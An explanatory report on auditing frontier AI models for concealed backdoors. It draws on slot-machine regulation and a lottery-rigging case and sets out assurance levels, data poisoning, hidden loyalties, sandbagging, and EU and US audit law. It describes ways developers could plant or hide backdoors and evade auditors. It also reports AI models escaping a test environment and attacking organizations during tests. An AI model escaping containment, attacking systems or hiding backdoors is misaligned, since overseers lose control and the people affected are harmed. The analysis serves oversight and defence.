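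Under these rules, the manufacturer or operator whose product is being tested chooses the laboratory and pays it a fee that the two agree between themselves. A manufacturer that finds one laboratory too strict can take its next machine to another. Laboratories may also sell manufacturers other advice, as long as it doesn't concern design. In a brochure, GLI (2024) lists consulting on lottery technology alongside its testing of random number generators. Selling such services gives a laboratory another reason to keep its customers happy, though it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

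An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' incentives matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid.

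Nevada has a partial substitute, since the Board can repeat a laboratory's work and cancel its registration. A laboratory that lost its registration would lose all its Nevada business, which should outweigh the fee from any one manufacturer. But this threat works only if the Board repeats enough work to have a real chance of catching a false report. It also relies on the Board's own staff, which included Harris.

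### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means splitting a task so that no single person can complete a fraud. If one person in a hundred would cheat given the chance, two people chosen independently would both be willing to cheat about once in 10,000 times. That estimate of the risk is too low if the second person trusts the first too much to check.

MUSL had some controls of this kind. Two colleagues were with Tipton when he entered the draw room in November 2010 and could watch what he did there. But his code was already in use elsewhere by then, and watching him type would not have shown them what it contained. Personal ties may have weakened other controls. MUSL's chief security officer, Ed Stefan, had known Tipton since university, helped him get the job and lived next door to him. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Stefan knew of the fraud, and he said he felt betrayed.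 But someone in that position is unlikely to suspect a friend's program of being fraudulent.

The most useful division of duties would have been to have different people write the program, compile it, install it and check the installed copy. Tipton took part in all four. If Wisconsin's own staff had installed a copy that came directly from the laboratory, he would have had to hide his routine in source code the laboratory would read. The XZ Utils attacker likewise benefited from being able to both change the code and publish releases.

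### People who speak up

When a company conceals something as a matter of policy, dividing the work among its employees may only increase the number who know. An outsider then depends on one of them to talk. Volk's murder is an extreme example of the danger of speaking up, but the risk of losing a job or career is enough to keep most people quiet.

AI companies have sometimes made it harder for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

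California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who found that a model quietly favored its developer's products might have to rely on more general employment law.

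An internal channel also helps little if the people who receive the reports are responsible for the concealment. Even honest managers may not act quickly. In 2015, MUSL's security officers wrote in a memo that they lacked confidence in its process for generating random numbers and recommended suspending some games. The public learned of the memo only because a lottery winner sued.

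## What an AI audit would need to rule out concealment

Nevada uses several controls to prevent slot machine rigging. Reviewers read the source code to look for backdoors, and inspectors use hashes to check whether a manufacturer has switched programs after approval. Programmers and manufacturers who cheat also risk losing their licenses. AI auditors have some version of most of these controls, but usually a weaker one.

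| Gaming control | Nearest AI equivalent | Does anyone do it now? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | Reading the training code and data, and probing the weights | AI companies do some of it themselves; outside auditors mostly work through an API | Poisoned data that looks innocent |
| Independent build | Replaying the training run | Anyone can replay parts of Open-1B, a small public model | Poisoned data that the developer declared; tampered random numbers, unless an outsider sets the seed |
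| Hash of the approved version | A hash of the weights, prompts, filters and settings, backed by attestation | Tools exist, but API customers rarely get a hash they can check | A backdoor already in the approved version |
| Field inspection | Tests through ordinary accounts; surprise visits to data centers | Researchers test online services; surprise visits are only a proposal | Triggers too rare to come up |
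| Approval of changes | A new check whenever the weights, prompt or filters change | Some companies, such as xAI, review prompt changes internally | Changes that someone makes without asking |
| Licensing of authors | Vetting everyone who can alter the training data or weights | No government issues such a license | An insider who passes the vetting |
| Sworn certification | An executive's oath that the auditor received complete records | Companies give auditors written statements; California penalizes some false safety claims | Anything the signer doesn't know about |

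These controls depend on one another. Checking a hash in a casino is useful because a reviewer has already read and understood the program it identifies. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way, so an AI auditor could copy all the other controls in the table perfectly and still certify a model with a backdoor.

Licensing and sworn statements would require a law but no new technology. Licensing would have to cover everyone who can alter the training data or the weights, including the contractors who write and rate training examples, which might mean thousands of people at a large company. Sworn statements would be easier to introduce. If an executive had to swear that the auditor had received all the training data, a prosecutor could bring a case over a withheld data set without proving that anyone had planted a backdoor.

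### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. Each level gives auditors more access than the one below and leaves them less to take on trust. The table shows their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model; a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
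| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal signals; samples of logs and training data; internal documents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All weights, training data, records and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

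In giving dates for levels 3 and 4, Brundage and colleagues assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. At the time, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working code for a cyberattack. They can switch off the filters that block some prompts and answers, and read the model's written reasoning. This should reveal basic failures in the safeguards and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But the auditors accept most of what the company tells them, and an audit at this level cannot detect "any intentional concealment".

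Auditors at level 2 rely more on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described. They also look for sandbagging and compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models. To learn how the company makes release decisions in practice, they read its records and question staff. These checks can expose sloppy work but could miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and anything outside the sample.

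Which models the auditors examine matters because an AI company has many at once, including internal research models, previews for partners and custom versions for customers. If a company has 40 versions and the auditors examine five at random, they will miss a single tampered version about 88% of the time. If the company suggests which five to examine, they may never see the tampered one.

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommended these two levels for the near term, with level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a goal for the most advanced developers. A company could therefore pass the best audit the researchers thought practical and still be hiding something.

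At level 3, the auditors stay for years, may investigate any system or decision, and are paid by someone other than the company. The company must account for its computing power, which makes a large undeclared training run hard to hide. Such an audit should catch most concealment, but it could fail if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties colluded. It also assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

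Accounting for computing power is much less useful against a small change. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The 250 malicious documents that were enough to backdoor a model with 13 billion weights would contain about 250,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens each. Training on those documents once would take

6 × 13 billion × 250,000 ≈ 2 × 10^16 operations

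A modern GPU running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in under a minute. Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 3 finding is that a company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. Any practical threshold would be far higher than the amount of computation the GPU would do in that time.

Level 4 borrows from arms control. Several independently selected teams inspect data centers at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement. The auditors should find even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could miss a completely new method of evasion or be fooled by an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI reported new weaknesses in widely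 used cryptography in December 2026, so such flaws are a real possibility.

Levels 3 and 4 are better mainly at exposing activity the company has kept from its auditors. But a company can also hide a backdoor in a model it has declared, trained on data it has handed over. The auditors then have to find it by examining the data and weights, and the tools for doing so have a mixed record.

### What auditors have built and tried since

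Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as closer to a think tank than an auditing firm and says it plans to run a few pilot audits.

Researchers have built some of the tools that the higher levels require. API-TAIL performs the kind of check on deployed models that level 2 requires. ReplayAudit and Training Witnesses are early versions of the proof of training that level 3 requires, but so far they cover only fairly small models. Anthropic's exercise with three saboteur models was an internal rehearsal. An outside auditor could use all of these methods, but only with access that companies don't routinely give.

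### What European law lets outsiders see

The European Union has the strongest powers of access. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

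Article 92 doesn't mention weights or training data, and source code alone would reveal little about a language model. The Commission could argue that "other technical means" include access to the weights, and it could ask about the data under Article 91. It also needs a specific reason to use Article 92, whereas Nevada's regulators don't need one to take a slot machine apart. The Commission must be either investigating serious risks across the EU or checking whether a company complies after documents have failed to settle the question.

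The first investigations may begin soon. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three organizations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or perhaps January. On December 6, the Commission had opened neither case and was still assessing the companies' answers to questions it had sent in October.

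Both companies had already disclosed the incidents, so these cases would not show whether the Commission can find what a company wants to hide. But they could clarify how early in a model's development the Commission's powers apply. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to incidents like these. If the exemption covers internal testing, a company might be able to hide an unreleased model from the Commission, even if its own staff were using that model to build the next one.

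The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act. According to Fortune, it calls on companies whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. That access helps auditors question a model, but it doesn't give them a right to inspect how the company made it.

### Voluntary access in the United States

American law gives outsiders less access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies but not to let auditors in. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies can give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. The 30-day review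 window is about as long as a level 1 audit, which cannot detect deliberate concealment.

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump promising that an "independent external auditor" will assess whether each company's internal controls are working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, points out that nobody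 announced a way to enforce it.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place, so an auditor could start a month before those standards are finished. The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

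In a letter to the Senate two weeks before the accord, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) said that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before the companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act and a third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organizations to do the testing.

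Brundage and colleagues also discuss embedding auditors in AI companies, as US regulators already do at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants. An auditor who works in the building for months can notice a project that nobody mentions in meetings, or hear from an engineer who would never write to a regulator. Embedded auditors would catch more if they could read training data and internal messages as well as test finished models. But they might become too friendly with the people they were checking.

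The three bills are only proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Nevada's private laboratories work on similar terms. Brundage and colleagues would not allow such payments at level 3.

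### Why developers resist deep access

Developers have good reasons to guard their weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and every auditor with access is one more person who could leak something or whose laptop could be hacked.

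The usual answer is to have auditors work with the weights at the company's offices, on devices that it supplies and monitors. The company can also restrict the data that leaves the room. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, sending out two terabytes would take about five and a half years.

If auditors work in a room the company controls, the company could watch which tests they run and prepare its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the work. A secure enclave, the protected area on some chips that makes attestation possible, can in principle hide the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the company. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

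Companies also worry that a firm auditing several developers could carry trade secrets from one to another. Privacy law or export controls may also prevent some auditors from seeing certain material. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and often use a "clean team", whose members see the confidential documents but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could also divide the audit, so that one team sees the data, another sees the weights and nobody sees everything.

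Splitting the audit among teams makes deliberate concealment harder to find. One team might notice that the training data contain unusually many conversations about a minor politician. Another might find that a few of the model's internal signals respond strongly to that politician's name. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify an investigation. At least one lead auditor therefore has to be able to compare the teams' findings.

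Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize documents that are too sensitive to share. If the company supplied the model, the summaries could leave out what the auditor was looking for. The auditor would therefore need to choose the model and check some summaries against the originals.

A level 2 audit also takes months, during which a competitor may release a better model. One proposed framework requires an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, but lets the developer go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A dishonest developer could also cause CAISI to miss the deadline by handing over its records late or in a disorganized mass.

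Auditors can do much of the work before a release. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as management and security once or twice a year, with shorter reviews of major releases. Auditors could also replay early parts of a training run before the run ends, if the developer has already committed to the data and weights for those parts.

The changes auditors ask a developer to make affect the cost of an audit more than the auditors' fees do. In the ReplayAudit tests, deterministic training and record-keeping made fine-tuning 13–50% slower. A similar slowdown would add $13 million to $50 million to a training run that used $100 million worth of computing, several times the estimated yearly cost of a level 3 audit. DeepSeek's experience suggests a company can pay much less if it designs its software to produce exactly repeatable results.

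A company may still refuse to share something. Financial auditors who can't get the evidence they need say so in their reports, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a dishonest company could call incriminating records a trade secret and still receive a clean report. An independent mediator could settle disputes about whether a company's reason is good enough.

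### What evidence three different claims need

The weakest of the three claims an auditor could make is that they found no known trigger, and black-box access is enough to support it. The report should list the kinds of trigger the auditors tried, how many prompts they sent, where the prompts came from and which version of the model they tested. It should also state how common a trigger could be without appearing in any of those prompts. If the auditors have access to the weights, they should also run the available backdoor scanners.

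Readers also need to know how good the auditors are at finding triggers. Someone outside the audit team could plant backdoors in 20 copies of a similar model and mix them with clean copies. If the auditors found 18 of the 20 and raised few false alarms, readers would have some reason to trust a clean result. With so few models, though, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%. That rate would also apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and a developer who learned how the auditors worked could build a different kind.

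To show that the deployed model is the one it tested, an auditor needs evidence from after the release. If anyone can download the model, the auditor can publish a hash of the tested version for users to check against their copy. If the model is offered as an online service, the auditor can repeat statistical tests through ordinary accounts at unpredictable times. These tests may be enough to catch a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but they are not enough to catch a developer who adds a backdoor with a secret key.

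Against such a developer, the auditor needs:

- a hash, calculated by the auditor, of the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and settings
- attestation from the machines that answer customers, which the customers' own software checks
- control over who can physically open those machines
- a record of every change since the audit

The claim should lapse as soon as the company changes any part of the approved configuration.

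To claim that no one with access planted anything, the auditor has to know how the developer made the model as well as which model is running. That requires:

- a complete record of what went into the model, including data, code, human ratings and any earlier model it started from
- a replay of the whole training run, using software that the auditor has independently checked
- random numbers that no single party could choose
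- a review of all the data and code that would recognize anything hidden there

The first three are expensive but possible in principle. Open-1B comes close to meeting the first two, apart from its proprietary software library.

Nobody knows how to do the fourth reliably for a large model. An attacker who writes all the poisoned documents by one method, and first tests that method on a similar reviewer, can make them all pass together. If there were 250 such documents and the reviewer had an independent 5% chance of recognizing each one, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^250, or about three in a million, but documents written by the same method are not independent. Even if the reviewer did flag 5% of them, those 12 or so documents could be lost among millions of false alarms.

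An auditor therefore can't yet make this claim about a large language model. With the first three kinds of evidence, the auditor could make the narrower claim that there is a record of everything that shaped the weights and who supplied it. If the model later turned out to have a hidden loyalty, investigators could examine that record, much as investigators examined the old draw computers that Wisconsin had kept.
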